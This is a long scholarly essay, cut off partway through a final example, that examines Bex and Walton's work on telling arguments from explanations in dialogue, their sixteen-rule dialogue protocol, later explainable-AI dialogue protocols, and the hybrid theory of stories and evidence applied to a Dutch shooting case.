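# Floris Bex and Douglas Walton on combining explanation and argumentation in dialogue

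## Telling an argument from an explanation

*Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, a short paper by Floris Bex and Douglas Walton, discusses how to tell whether someone is arguing for a claim or explaining it. In their sense, an argument gives reasons meant to convince someone of a claim that is in doubt, while an explanation is meant to help someone understand something they already accept as true. Both often take the form "B because A", and the same sentence can serve as either. Bex and Walton hold that we can't distinguish the two by the logic of the sentence and have to look at what the speaker is doing in the conversation.

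Walton (1942–2020) was a Canadian philosopher of argumentation. *In memoriam Douglas N. Walton* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2020) credits him with more than 50 books and dates his work with computer scientists from the late 1990s, after a long career in philosophy. McBurney and Parsons describe in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols* how his ideas later shaped the design of software agents that argue with one another. Bex works on AI and law, and held posts at Groningen and Dundee before Utrecht and Tilburg. He and colleagues had built a "hybrid theory" of legal evidence, in which arguments support or attack causal stories. Anyone who combines arguments and explanations in this way needs a way to tell them apart.

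The paper first appeared at a workshop in Montpellier on 27 August 2012, in the proceedings edited by Grasso, Green and Reed, *The 12th Workshop on Computational Models of Natural Argument* (2012). The journal *Argument & Computation* published it in 2016, in volume 7, issue 1, pages 55 to 68, and PhilArchive's record matches. The University of Windsor's repository dates its copy 2011 but cites the same volume and pages. That date can't be right, because the journal's first volume came out in 2010.

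The word "why" can introduce two different questions: why is it the case that p, and why should anyone believe that p? The philosopher of science Carl Hempel separated them in a passage quoted in Dufour's *Argument or Explanation* (2017). Formal models of conversation allowed only the second. *Argumentation Without Arguments* (2010) places Charles Hamblin among the first to propose such models for argumentation. In his book *Fallacies* (1970), he described a "Why-Because System with Questions", in which two participants take turns under a protocol, a set of rules that fix which moves are open at each point. Each has a running list of commitments, the statements that they have publicly accepted and that the other side can hold them to. A speaker takes on a commitment by making a statement, agreeing to someone else's, or saying other things from which it clearly follows. Bex and Walton list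 three possible replies to the question "Why A?": assert A, give up the commitment to A, or state some B together with "if B then A".

Suppose someone in this system says that the space shuttle Challenger exploded after liftoff, and a listener who saw it happen on television asks why. The speaker may repeat the claim, withdraw it, or offer premises from which it follows. Those premises could even state the cause (an O-ring failed, and if an O-ring fails the craft explodes), but they would count as proof of an explosion that nobody doubts, and the listener has no way to ask for an explanation instead.

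### Three tests

Logic textbooks classify a passage as an argument if the statement it gives reasons for is in doubt, and as an explanation if people generally take that statement as true. Bex and Walton apply this test to two sentences from a widely used textbook by Patrick Hurley. "The Challenger exploded because an O-ring failed in a booster rocket" is an explanation, since the explosion (the explanandum, or fact to be explained) needs no proof. The other sentence, which says that cows can digest grass and humans can't because cows have enzymes that humans lack, also counts as an explanation. This second verdict is a little less secure, and Bex and Walton say only that it "seems fairly plausible" to treat the fact about cows as common knowledge.

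The test works as long as the reader knows who doubts what. Dufour found a sentence in a primary school booklet on proteins which said that in a crystal the proteins all point the same way, and therefore they all send the same signal to the detector. He could see that the writer was giving a reason, but he couldn't tell whether it was an argument or an explanation, because he had no opinion about either half of the sentence.

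Indicator words such as "therefore", "since" and "because" don't help much to tell an argument from an explanation. Govier, in *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different* (1987), compares two passages that use "thus". In one, censorship boards that meet in secret escape public accountability, accountability is essential, and thus the boards should keep records and open them to the public. In the other, a woman ate about as much as usual but got far more exercise, and thus lost a lot of weight over the summer. The first "thus" introduces a claim that needs support, while the second introduces a fact that the writer takes for granted.

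The shape of the reasoning does not separate explanations from arguments. An explainer seems at first to reason backwards along a causal rule, a step logicians call abduction: p causes q, and q is the case, so p may explain q. An arguer seems to reason forwards, from a premise p and a rule that takes p to q, which need not be causal. But people often give causal and abductive arguments, and someone can explain with a rule that runs the other way, from q as evidence to p.

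The form of a piece of reasoning does little to show whether it is an argument or an explanation. In an example from Hahn and Tešić's *Argument and Explanation* (2023), someone walks into the kitchen, finds nibbled cheese and concludes that there was a mouse. The reasoner reaches the same conclusion whether the rule is written as "mice cause nibbled cheese" or as "nibbled cheese is evidence of mice". The mouse explains the nibbled cheese, which nobody doubts, while the cheese is an argument that there was a mouse, which somebody might doubt. In Hempel's model of scientific explanation, a complete explanation is itself a deductive argument from a general law and some particular facts to the thing explained.

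### What the speaker is doing

Bex and Walton base their own distinction between argument and explanation on speech act theory, which treats an utterance as an action such as claiming, asking or promising. The theory separates the content of an utterance from its illocutionary force, which is what the speaker is doing in saying it. A person can assert, ask about, challenge or promise the same proposition. Bex and Walton describe force as the intention behind the utterance. On this view, arguing and explaining are different acts that can be performed with exactly the same words.

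A companion paper, *Argumentation and explanation in the context of dialogue* (Bex, Budzynska and Walton, 2012), gives an everyday example. An employee arrives at ten and his boss asks why he is late. He can accept that he is late and explain that the bridge was open and he had to wait. Or he can dispute that he is late at all, because his contract doesn't specify his hours.

Both papers use a conversation about some old warehouses as their running example. Allen says that the Evanston City Council should make it illegal to tear them down. Beth asks what the justification is for preserving them. Allen says that they are architecturally valuable. She asks why they are so valuable, and he replies that the older buildings lend the town its distinctive character. Allen's opening remark and Beth's first question have the same content, the proposed ban. He asserts it, while her word "justification"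 shows that she is asking for an argument for it, a move that dialogue theorists call a challenge.

Beth's second question contains no such word. If she doubts that the warehouses are valuable, she is challenging Allen again, and his last remark is an argument. If she accepts that they are valuable but can't see why, she wants an explanation, and the same remark is an explanation. The authors say that the context decides which it is, meaning the utterance that the speaker is replying to and what the other participants know and intend. Bex, Budzynska and Walton make it depend on whether Beth believes, or has openly accepted, that the warehouses are valuable. She hasn't said, so they assume that she is asking for an explanation and add "I don't understand" to her question in their diagram of the conversation. Bex and Walton leave the case undecided and would have someone ask her which she meant.

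The diagram follows the Argument Interchange Format, a common scheme for drawing arguments as graphs so that different software tools can share them. One side of the graph shows the conversation, with a node for each utterance and for each step from an utterance to its reply. The other side shows the reasoning, with a node for each proposition and for each inference between propositions. A third kind of node connects the two sides and records illocutionary force. For a plain assertion, it joins the utterance to the proposition asserted.

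To represent arguing and explaining, Bex, Budzynska and Walton connect a step in the dialogue to an inference. An "arguing" node connects the step from Beth's first question to Allen's reply with the inference from architectural value to the ban on demolition. An "explaining" node connects the step from her second question to his reply with the inference from the town's character to architectural value. They considered attaching these labels to Allen's utterances alone but decided against it, because an utterance taken alone looks like any other assertion, and Allen argues only when he answers a challenge.

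The notation is neat, and it makes the thesis visible because the two inference nodes are of the same type. Changing the label on the link turns an explanation into an argument and leaves the reasoning side of the graph unchanged. But somebody has to decide about Beth before drawing the link, and the notation doesn't help with that. The three authors acknowledge that how to define doubt and understanding is still an open question.

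### Circular arguments and circular explanations

Students who have just taken a logic course tend to see arguments everywhere, and may then see a fallacy in an explanation that contains none. Bex and Walton illustrate this with arguing in a circle, also known as begging the question. A bank manager asks Smith for a credit reference. Smith says that his friend Jones will vouch for him. The manager asks how the bank can know that Jones is trustworthy, and Smith vouches for Jones. Smith's credit now depends on Jones's word, which depends on Smith's own, so the manager has no more reason to lend than before.

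An argument fails if the listener could accept one of its premises only by first accepting the conclusion. A circular argument can avoid this fault. Suppose that a third party, whose honesty doesn't depend on either man, also vouches for Jones. Smith and Jones still vouch for each other, but the manager now has an independent reason to trust Jones, so the argument can work.

A circular explanation fails when it is uninformative, which is a different fault from begging the question. Some circular explanations are informative because the process they describe is itself circular. Bex and Walton give the example of a diabetic whose extra weight raises his insulin, which makes him eat more and gain more weight. Whether or not the physiology is right, an account of a feedback process would be worse if it left out the loop. In the companion paper, an economist blames a state's recession on people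 leaving because taxes are too high, then blames the high taxes on unemployment from the recession. Her explanation may or may not be good economics, but it doesn't beg the question, because nobody asked her to prove that there was a recession.

In the introduction to the version that Grasso and colleagues printed, Bex and Walton write that begging the question "is not" a fallacy in an explanation, but in the Windsor copy they write that it "may not be". The second wording is better, because they also allow for circular explanations that explain nothing.

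The extended warehouse conversation mixes argument and explanation. Allen's remark about the town's character can be read as an argument that the warehouses are valuable. Beth then says "OK agreed" and asks why the older buildings lend the town its distinctive character. Allen answers that the warehouses are valuable architecturally. He has gone from character to value and back again, which looks a lot like the Smith and Jones example.

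Bex and Walton argue that this circle is harmless. Beth has accepted the point about character, so Allen doesn't have to prove it, and his last remark is meant to help her understand it. His argument for the warehouses' value rests on a premise she has granted, and he does not use their value to prove that premise. If Beth had doubted the point about character and asked for evidence, the same remark would have begged the question.

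This clears Allen of the fallacy, but by Bex and Walton's own standard he may not have explained anything. The diabetic's loop runs through time, since today's weight affects tomorrow's, but no such process connects the warehouses' value with the town's character. Beth now knows that the buildings are valuable because they give the town its character, and that they give the town its character because they are valuable. It is hard to see what she understands that she didn't before. Bex and Walton claim only that the circle "could help" her.

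### Does the answer work?

That example depends entirely on the words "OK agreed". Without them, the reader would have to return to the textbook test and ask whether Beth doubts the claim. This is a problem for the appeal to intention, because Bex and Walton work out what Allen is doing largely from what Beth accepts. Anyone who already knew what Beth accepts could have applied the textbook test and reached the same verdict without a theory of speech acts.

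Bex and Walton do improve on the textbook approach, because a participant in a dialogue can check what this particular listener has conceded, whereas a textbook reader has to guess what people in general take for granted. Atkinson and colleagues explain that computer scientists valued Walton's work on commitment for this reason. In KQML, a 1990s language for messages between software agents, the conditions for "telling" someone something included the speaker knowing what the hearer wanted to know, which nobody could verify. A commitment, by contrast, is public, because a person who asserts something is bound by it for the rest of that dialogue, whether or not they believe it. Oddly, Bex and Walton then define force as an intention, which is again a private state. In their worked examples, the commitments seem to do most to distinguish arguments from explanations, and one infers the intention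 from them afterwards.

Dufour asks who gets to decide whether a claim is in doubt. He regards Pythagoras's theorem as an eternal truth, but his son can't believe it, so he shows the boy a proof. By Ralph Johnson's definition the proof should be an argument, but by Robert Pinto's it seems to be an explanation. Under Bex and Walton's rules it is clearly an argument, because both parties must have accepted a statement before either may explain it, and the boy doesn't believe the theorem.

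The same rule works less well for listeners who have no opinion, another of Dufour's cases. Such a listener hasn't accepted the claim, so a speaker may argue for it but not explain it. A teacher who tells a class why cows can digest grass would be arguing, unless the children had first agreed that cows can. This is tolerable as a convention for software, but it treats listeners who have never thought about a claim the same as those who doubt it.

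A speaker and a listener can also disagree about whether the speaker is arguing or explaining. Letia and Groza's *Interleaved argumentation and explanation in dialog* (2012), in the same workshop volume, describes a scholar and an administrator discussing a department's money. The scholar says, as an explanation, that partial income has gone up because student numbers have. The administrator thinks that higher wages have pushed that income down, and so takes the statement as a disputable argument. The scholar comes to see it as an argument too only when the administrator says so. By Bex and Walton's definition of force, the scholar was explaining, even though their rules didn't entitle him to.

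Some utterances seem to both argue and explain. S. N. Thomas, who abandoned the distinction in his logic textbook, used a passage about managers whom a company has labelled nonpromotable. The company sidelines and merely tolerates them, and they have few legal rights, so there is great potential for insecurity and fear. A reader who doubted that such managers feel insecure might be persuaded by the explanation of how the insecurity arises.

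Govier concedes to Thomas that arguments and explanations overlap, but she keeps the distinction because plenty of good arguments explain nothing. One of her examples comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. If doctors are almost always right about which children will catch measles, then Dr Smith's prediction that Susan will catch it is good evidence that she will. But the prediction doesn't explain why she catches it, because predictions don't cause measles. This is awkward for Bex and Walton, who say that looking at the dialogue is the only correct way to draw the distinction. They can reply that a hopeless explanation is still an attempt to explain. That seems fair, but then the dialogue shows only whether someone is trying to argue or explain, and whether their reasons could succeed depends on what those reasons are.

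The difference between argument and explanation can lie in the acts even if the two overlap. *Reasons* (2014) treats explaining and justifying as distinct acts that can draw on the same reasons. One remark can also explain one thing and support another without undermining this view. If the boss accepts the story about the bridge, the employee who was late can then use it as a reason not to fire him.

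The harder case is when a speaker uses one remark both to argue for a claim and to explain it. J. L. Austin and John Searle, who founded speech act theory, assumed that a speaker performs only one illocutionary act per utterance. *Doing More Than One Thing in Saying* (2026) surveys the work of a growing number of philosophers who reject this assumption. Bex and Walton still make it when they mark Allen's reply "arguing or explaining?", by which they mean that it is one or the other and that there is too little evidence to tell which. Their rules don't let him do both with a single listener, because he can argue for a claim only if she hasn't accepted it and explain it only if she has. If Beth were half-persuaded that the warehouses are valuable, and would believe it more firmly once she saw where their value came from, the rules would still count her as either accepting the claim or not.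 If she accepts it while a friend beside her doubts it, Allen explains the claim to Beth and argues for it to the friend with the same sentence about the character of the town.

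## Rules for a dialogue that both argues and explains

Whether Allen is arguing or explaining depends on what Beth has already accepted, so a dialogue that allows both needs a record of what she has accepted. Bex and Walton describe such a dialogue as a two-player game with a list of moves, rules for how each move changes the players' commitments, and a protocol of sixteen rules. They call it an example of a system and based it on earlier systems, including Walton's own.

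Five of the moves are standard in formal models of argument. A player can claim φ, argue ψ because φ, challenge φ (ask for an argument for it), concede φ or retract φ. The other five are for explaining. A player can explain ψ because φ, request an explanation of φ, admit being unable to explain φ, or respond positively or negatively to an explanation to indicate whether they understood it. Players are committed to whatever they claim, argue, explain or concede until they retract it. Presumably someone who says "ψ because φ" is committed to both ψ and φ.

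In the workshop version that Grasso and colleagues printed, a player who hears the argument "ψ because φ" may challenge φ, the reason. The copy in the Windsor repository is missing the Greek letters, so a reader can't tell which part of the argument the player may challenge.

Three of the protocol rules apply to every move:

1. The players take turns.
2. Nobody may make exactly the same move twice.
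3. Nobody may take on a commitment that contradicts their existing ones.

Seven more govern arguing:

4. A player may argue for a proposition only if that player is committed to it and the other isn't.
5. A player may argue against a proposition only if the other player is committed to it and the arguer isn't.
6. A challenge to φ may follow only "claim φ" or "argue ψ because φ".
7. A player who faces a challenge to φ must either argue for φ or retract it.
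8. A player may challenge a proposition only if the other player is committed to it and the challenger isn't.
9. A player may concede only what the other player is committed to.
10. A player may retract only an existing commitment.

The last six govern explaining:

11. A player may request an explanation only of something that both players are committed to.
12. The player who asks must have no explanation scheme for it.
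13. The other player must either explain it or admit inability.
14. A player may explain only what both players are committed to.
15. The explainer must have an explanation scheme for it, and the listener must lack one.
16. A positive or negative response always follows an explanation.

### Which "why?" a player may ask

Suppose that Beth wants to ask Allen "why φ?" She may challenge φ, which asks Allen for an argument, only if he is committed to φ and she is not. She may request an explanation of φ only if they are both committed to it. These conditions can't hold together, so she never has a choice between the two questions, and conceding φ changes which one she can ask.

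Walton later built a system called Why2 around this idea in *Practical Reasoning in Arguments and Explanations* (2015). In Why2, argument and explanation differ in the conditions that hold before and after each kind of request.

The table applies Bex and Walton's rules to each turn of the conversation about the Evanston warehouses. P is the claim that the council should protect the warehouses, V that they are architecturally valuable, and C that the older buildings give the town its distinctive character. Bex and Walton print no such table themselves.

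| Turn | Player | Move | Allen's commitments | Beth's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allen | claim P | P | none |
| 2 | Beth | challenge P | P | none |
| 3 | Allen | argue P because V | P, V | none |
| 4 | Beth | challenge V | P, V | none |
| 5 | Allen | argue V because C | P, V, C | none |
| 6 | Beth | concede C, then request an explanation of C | P, V, C | C |
| 7 | Allen | explain C because V | P, V, C | C |

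Bex and Walton leave it ambiguous whether Beth's question in turn 4, "Why are they so valuable?", challenges Allen or asks for an explanation. Under their own rules it must be a challenge, because she hasn't conceded that the warehouses are valuable. To ask for an explanation, she would first have to agree that they are, as she does in turn 6.

Bex and Walton's rules create commitments only through moves, so Beth's silence does not commit her to V. But when they apply the rules to the Challenger explosion and the cows, they treat both players as committed to these facts because they are common knowledge, although nobody in the examples has conceded anything. One might therefore reply that Beth has accepted V silently. The players could start with a list of agreed facts, which would cover the Challenger explosion. It would help less with the warehouses, because it isn't obvious whether their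 architectural value belongs on the list.

In turn 6 Beth makes two moves at once: she concedes a point and asks a question. The rules don't forbid this. If they did, she would have to concede the point, wait for Allen to make a move, and then ask her question. The conversation stops after turn 7, when she still has to give him a positive or negative response.

A more serious gap appears when the listener accepts the explanandum but doubts the explanation. The employee who blames the open bridge for his lateness may explain it because he and his boss agree that he is late. The boss suspects that the bridge didn't open that morning and wants evidence. He can't ask for it, because a challenge may follow only a claim or an argument, and the employee has made neither. He may only indicate whether he understands the explanation, which he does. Afterwards he could argue that the bridge wasn't open,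 but he would then have to give his own reasons, whereas a challenge would require the employee to give some. A simple repair is to let a challenge follow "explain ψ because φ" too, and to count it as a permissible response to an explanation.

### Explanation schemes

An explanation scheme, or script, is a generic pattern of events. Bex and Walton take the idea from Roger Schank, a cognitive scientist who held that people understand a story by fitting it to patterns they already know. For example, if a man enters a restaurant, orders a hamburger, takes off his pants and offers them to the waiter, the story makes no sense because it doesn't fit the usual script for eating out. If we then learn that the waiter had spilled hot soup on the man's legs, the story fits a different script, about what people do when hot liquid lands on their clothes. Schank called the part of a story that doesn't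 make sense an anomaly, and he saw explanation as a way to repair it.

The rules depend on whether a player has a scheme for the fact in question, and the restaurant example shows why that is the wrong test. A listener who is puzzled by the man's behavior probably already has a script about hot liquid, but she doesn't know that the waiter spilled the soup. If having the script counts as having a scheme for what the man did, the rules don't allow her to ask about it or anyone to explain it to her. Bex and Walton's Challenger example has the same problem. They hold that a listener can follow the O-ring explanation only if she already knows roughly how rockets work, how a failed ring could lead to a fuel leak, and that the boosters are attached to the spacecraft, so she needs much of the script before the explanation starts. It would be better to require only that she doesn't yet have an explanation.

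Even then, a player would have trouble obeying the rule. The schemes are in each player's own knowledge base, so Allen can look up what Beth has conceded but not what she knows. If she asks him for an explanation, he can infer that she lacks one, provided she follows the rules. If he volunteers an explanation, which the rules seem to allow, he has to guess whether she already has one. The rules also exclude some ordinary conversations. For example, a teacher can't ask why cows can digest grass to find out whether a pupil has learned it, and the pupil can't explain it to her, because she already has the explanation.

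### When an explanation doesn't satisfy

Bex and Walton add a diagram of what happens when an explanation fails. The listener asks a why-question and the explainer answers with a story. If the listener finds an anomaly in the story, the explainer tries to explain the anomaly too. If this satisfies the listener, he accepts the explanation and the dialogue ends. Otherwise he probes deeper, and the two shift to an examination dialogue, a more adversarial exchange that tests the story. For example, a questioner might confront a witness with inconsistencies in his earlier answers to find out whether he is trustworthy. The examination ends when the story has either passed or failed the test.

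A program that implemented the sixteen rules as written would not produce the dialogue in the diagram. The players have no move for pointing out an anomaly or for opening or closing an examination, and no rule covers what comes after a negative response. The listener can't repeat her request, since nobody may make the same move twice. She could ask about the reason she has just heard, but only after conceding that it is true. The explainer may offer a different explanation but doesn't have to.

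Bex and Walton also use examination to ask someone like Beth what she meant by an ambiguous "why?" Later in the paper they call this a clarification dialogue, which is a better name because the question is a friendly request rather than an adversarial test.

Walton's earlier system, described in *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (2011), uses examination for another purpose. That system covers only explanation, in opening, explanation and closing stages. An explanation succeeds when the listener comes to understand, and an examination afterwards tests whether she has. This test is useful, and the positive response in the combined system doesn't replace it, because a listener can sincerely report that she understands and be wrong.

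Arioua and Croitoru (2015), in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, extended Walton's system and supplied formal rules for shifting between dialogues. The listener can ask about the specific part of an explanation she doesn't understand, and both players can go back to earlier points. The system keeps each item she asks about in a store until she indicates that she understands it. If the store is empty at the end, the explanation counts as successful, though Arioua and Croitoru concede that this can't guarantee real understanding.

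The players may shift from explaining to arguing right after the explainer offers an explanation. The argument must be about one of the reasons in that explanation, and the explainer defends that reason while keeping his earlier commitments. In Bex and Walton's example, the explainer tells the listener why coal is black, and one of his reasons is that the earth is more than a million years old. She finds this implausible and asks him to justify it. He gives two arguments, she concedes, and they return to the explanation. The suspicious boss could use the same shift to ask for evidence about the bridge.

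This is a clear improvement, but it only lets the players argue in the middle of an explanation, not the other way around. The system therefore doesn't cover the warehouse conversation, which starts with a disputed claim and turns to explanation in turn 6.

A second difficulty is that the system treats being convinced as understanding, although it is supposed to distinguish the two. If the explainer wins an argument about a reason, the system deletes that reason from the store of things the listener hasn't understood. But she may now be convinced that the earth is very old and still have no idea what this has to do with the color of coal.

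Arioua and Croitoru also forbid an explainer to use anything that is still in the store, so that he can't explain in circles. This would rule out some informative circular explanations, such as the one about the diabetic's weight and insulin. Arioua and Croitoru prove that any dialogue ends after finitely many steps if the explainer has a finite stock of explanations, but the proof doesn't cover dialogues that include shifts.

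### Protocols since 2019

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, objected that models such as Walton's were idealized and that nobody had checked them against data. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and supreme court transcripts, and labelled each part by hand as a question, explanation, argument and so on. People did switch from explaining to arguing and back, typically when the listener questioned one of the explainer's claims. Arguments were common between humans, except on Reddit, and rare between humans and chatbots.

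The model that Madumal and colleagues drew from this allows any number of arguments inside an explanation. It has no separate examination stage, and the listener only affirms that she has understood. It also has no commitment rules, because they couldn't observe commitments in their data. This is a concern for applying Bex and Walton's rules to real conversations, since people may not often state what they accept as explicitly as Beth does.

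They then tried the model on 14 people playing Ticket to Ride, a game in which players compete to build railway routes. Software predicted an opponent's next routes from their gaze, which an eye tracker followed, and the participant could discuss the predictions in a chat window. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the model. In the other five, the moves overlapped in ways the model didn't allow, such as an argument starting right after a follow-up question that no one had answered yet.

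The figure of 96 is less impressive than it looks, because a hidden human wrote the software's messages following the model's rules, so one side of every conversation fitted the model by design. Madumal and colleagues compared their model with Bex and Walton's diagram on paper but didn't test the two against each other.

They also drew the line between argument and explanation in a different place from Bex and Walton. In one of their examples, the participant contradicts a prediction by writing that the opponent is going to El Paso. They label this an argument, although the participant gives no reason. The "explanations" in the game include predictions about the opponent's plans and reasons for believing them, and the participant hadn't accepted those predictions beforehand. Under Bex and Walton's rules, the remark about El Paso would be a claim and the reasons for the predictions would be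 arguments. The study is good evidence that people mix disagreement with explanation, but it can't show whether they follow the sixteen rules. In the Gothenburg dissertation *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) also looks to human dialogue strategies as a foundation for explainable AI.

Castagna, McBurney and Parsons (2024), in *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue*, wanted to avoid switching between dialogues. They criticize Bex and Walton for requiring a listener to move to a separate examination to evaluate an explanation. In their protocol, the explainer states an explanation and the listener must either deny it or ask about it. Both sides then state, ask, deny, concede or reject until one of them runs out of moves. The explainer has the burden of proof and wins if the listener concedes and leaves. If either side leaves after rejecting the other's last point, the result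 is a draw.

Because the protocol treats each question or denial as an attack on an earlier statement, Castagna and colleagues can connect it to a standard theory of argument. In that theory, a set of arguments is admissible if none of them attacks another and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks one of its members. Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer can win or draw exactly when the opening explanation belongs to an admissible set. A win therefore means that the explanation can withstand the objections, which a positive response in Bex and Walton's system cannot show.

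The drawback is that explaining becomes a kind of arguing. In their example, the explainer predicts rain because it is windy and dark clouds are coming. The listener asks why, given that it's sunny, and the explainer cites the forecast on Channel 717. The listener replies that the channel is unreliable, especially about the weather, and the explainer gives up. Nobody had accepted that it would rain, so by Bex and Walton's definition this is entirely an argument. A listener who accepted everything and only wanted to understand it better would have to ask a question, which would count as an attack under the protocol.

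Castagna and colleagues also argue that whenever the explainer wins, the dialogue transfers understanding. Their proof assumes that both sides agreed beforehand on the language and the basic facts. This agreement lets the two sides understand each other, but the listener could still concede every point without grasping why the event happened. Castagna and colleagues left testing the quality of the resulting explanations to future user studies.

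## Inference to the best explanation in legal proof

Bex and Walton's rules let a player explain only what both players accept, and the explanation should help the listener understand it. Criminal courts need explanations for a different purpose, which is to decide what happened. The parties may agree that a man is dead but disagree about how he died. If one account explains his death and the other known facts better than its rivals, the court may conclude that this account is true. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone learns that Tim and Harry have been jogging together and concludes that they are friends again, because that would best explain the jogging.

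When a textbook explains the Challenger explosion by the failure of an O-ring, nobody disputes either the explosion or its cause. For an investigator who doesn't yet know what went wrong, the failed O-ring is a hypothesis. She knows the explosion happened, and a failed O-ring would explain it better than anything else she has thought of. She therefore concludes that an O-ring failed, using her explanation of the explosion as an argument for its cause.

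Pardo and Allen (2007), in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation*, apply inference to the best explanation to trials. In one of their everyday examples, today's newspaper reports that the Cubs won, and the best explanation is that they did. The explanandum here, the newspaper's report, is itself a piece of evidence. A court could likewise ask whether a witness testified to an event because it happened or because she is lying. Bex and his colleagues preferred to keep testimony out of the stories and use it as a premise in arguments.

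### Causal rules and evidential rules

*A Hybrid Formal Theory of Arguments, Stories and Criminal Evidence*, by Bex, van Koppen and colleagues (2010), gave the hybrid theory a full logical form. They wanted to combine arguments with stories because arguments alone cut a case into pieces, so nobody can see how the events fit together. Relying only on stories is dangerous because a coherent story with little evidence can seem more believable than a messier one with a lot.

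The theory has two kinds of rules, both of which allow exceptions. A causal rule, φ₁, …, φₙ >>c ψ, such as "being shot in the head causes death", means that if φ₁ to φₙ hold, they have presumably caused ψ. An evidential rule, φ₁, …, φₙ >>e ψ, such as "if a witness testifies that p, then p", means that φ₁ to φₙ are presumably evidence for ψ.

Stories are built from a causal theory, CT = (Rc, H, F). Rc is a set of causal rules, H is a set of hypothetical events that anyone may assume, and F is the set of explananda, the facts to be explained. A story is a finite sequence of events, each of which either belongs to H or follows from earlier events by a rule in Rc. It explains a set of facts if it includes all of them, contains no contradiction and doesn't use two rules with the same consequent. The last condition keeps a story from combining two rival causes of a death.

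Arguments are built from an evidential theory, ET = (Re, K), where Re is a set of evidential rules and K is a knowledge base. K consists of the evidence Ke, such as the fact that a witness gave certain testimony, and a set of commonsense assumptions Ka. An argument is a finite sequence of lines, each of which either belongs to K or follows from earlier lines by a rule in Re.

Arguments can attack each other in three ways. An argument rebuts another if it contradicts a conclusion that the other drew by a rule. It undercuts the other if it shows that one of the other's rules doesn't apply, for instance because the witness is a liar. It undermines the other if it contradicts one of the other's commonsense assumptions. No argument can undermine the evidence itself, because a witness who lied still gave that testimony. An argument that survives the attacks on it is justified, one that loses is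 overruled, and one that ties with a rival is defensible.

A hybrid theory is a pair, HT = (ET, CT), in which every explanandum must be the conclusion of a justified argument based on evidence. This condition connects the two parts, and it means that nobody has to explain an event that may not have happened.

Bex and colleagues then define five sets for comparing stories:

- **Evidential support**, E⁺(S): the pieces of evidence from which a justified or defensible argument leads to an event or causal rule in story S.
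- **Evidential contradiction**, E⁻(S): the pieces of evidence from which such an argument leads to the contrary of an event or rule in S.
- **Evidential gaps**, Eᴳ(S): the events in S that no evidence supports or contradicts.
- **Plausibility**, P⁺(S): the commonsense assumptions that support S.
- **Implausibility**, P⁻(S): the commonsense assumptions that contradict S.

Story A is better than story B if more pieces of evidence support A than B and no more contradict it, or if at least as many support it and fewer contradict it. If the stories tie on both counts, the same comparison applies to plausibility and implausibility, and if they tie there too, the story with fewer gaps is better. Evidence is compared first so that a false story can't be preferred to a true one just because it is more plausible.

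### Two stories about a shooting

Bex and colleagues test the theory on a simplified version of a Dutch case. Nicole Lammers had left her boyfriend, Danny Rijkbloem. A few days later she and her parents went to his house to collect her things. A quarrel turned into a scuffle, and her father died of a gunshot to the head.

The prosecution's story has six events: Lammers and Rijkbloem argue, Rijkbloem has a gun, he pulls it out, he shoots Lammers at close range, the bullet hits Lammers in the head, and Lammers dies. Rijkbloem's story has seven events: the two men argue, Mrs. Lammers has a gun, she pulls it out, Rijkbloem hits her hand, the gun goes off, the bullet hits Lammers in the head, and Lammers dies.

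Nicole testified that she remembered Rijkbloem shooting her father, and Rijkbloem testified that he did not shoot him. The arguments from these testimonies rebut each other. The prosecution could try to undercut Rijkbloem's argument by saying that suspects are untrustworthy, but an expert in criminal psychology says that they are no less trustworthy than other witnesses. Neither argument defeats the other, so both are defensible. A coroner's statement that the bullet in the victim's brain caused his death supports a causal rule that both stories use.

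The commonsense assumption that "people like Rijkbloem" threaten violence at the slightest provocation also supports the step from the quarrel to the gun. Another such assumption, that most women don't have guns, contradicts Rijkbloem's story.

Bex and colleagues conclude that the coroner and one witness support each story, that no evidence contradicts either, and that the prosecution's story wins because it is more plausible. These counts don't follow from their definitions. Rijkbloem's denial contradicts the prosecution's story, as they point out a few pages earlier. It also doesn't support his story as they list it, because "Rijkbloem did not shoot Lammers" isn't one of the seven events. The table gives the counts that follow from the definitions, both for his story as listed and for his story with the denial added as an eighth event. It counts the coroner's evidence as one item.

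| | Prosecution's story | Rijkbloem's story as listed | Rijkbloem's story with his denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Evidence against | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Commonsense assumptions for | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Commonsense assumptions against | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If we use the story as listed, neither side wins. The prosecution has more evidence for its story but also more against it, and the definition doesn't rank such pairs, although Bex and colleagues describe it as a total ordering. If we add the denial, each story has two pieces of evidence for it and one against. Plausibility then breaks the tie and the prosecution wins, which matches the paper's conclusion.

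It is uncomfortable that a homicide case should depend on an assumption about what "people like Rijkbloem" do. The theory lets the defence undermine that assumption, but it counts until someone does. This is partly because the simplified comparison leaves out evidence that Bex and colleagues mention earlier in the paper: a forensic report that the fatal bullet resembled ammunition from Rijkbloem's house, and testimony from both women that he had a gun. If they had included this evidence, the prosecution's story would have beaten Rijkbloem's amended story on evidence alone.

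Bex and colleagues admit that counting has a more general weakness, since one highly credible and relevant piece of evidence can be worth more than several that have little to do with the crime. They therefore suggest treating the criteria as guidelines for a careful decision rather than hard rules.

### A game for investigators

The hybrid theory evaluates a case at one moment, but investigators build their stories over time and can become attached to the first one. Bex and Prakken (2008), in *Investigating Stories in a Formal Dialogue Game*, designed a two-player game to prevent this tunnel vision. The players are crime analysts who both want to find the best explanation, but the rules make them compete.

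Players in the game can argue, explain, concede or retract, and both start committed to the explananda. Bex and Prakken compare explanations by evidential coverage, the number of sources of evidence that a non-overruled argument connects to the explanation. Evidence for the explanandum itself doesn't count. A player is winning when he alone is committed to the explanation with the highest coverage. The other player has to keep making moves until he takes the lead, and the game ends when both are committed to the best explanation.

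In Bex and Walton's example, someone has robbed a supermarket and the police find a man called Haaknat hiding in a moat in a nearby park. The fact to be explained is that the police found him there.

1. Player 1 explains that Haaknat robbed the supermarket, fled and hid. With no rival explanation, player 1 is winning.
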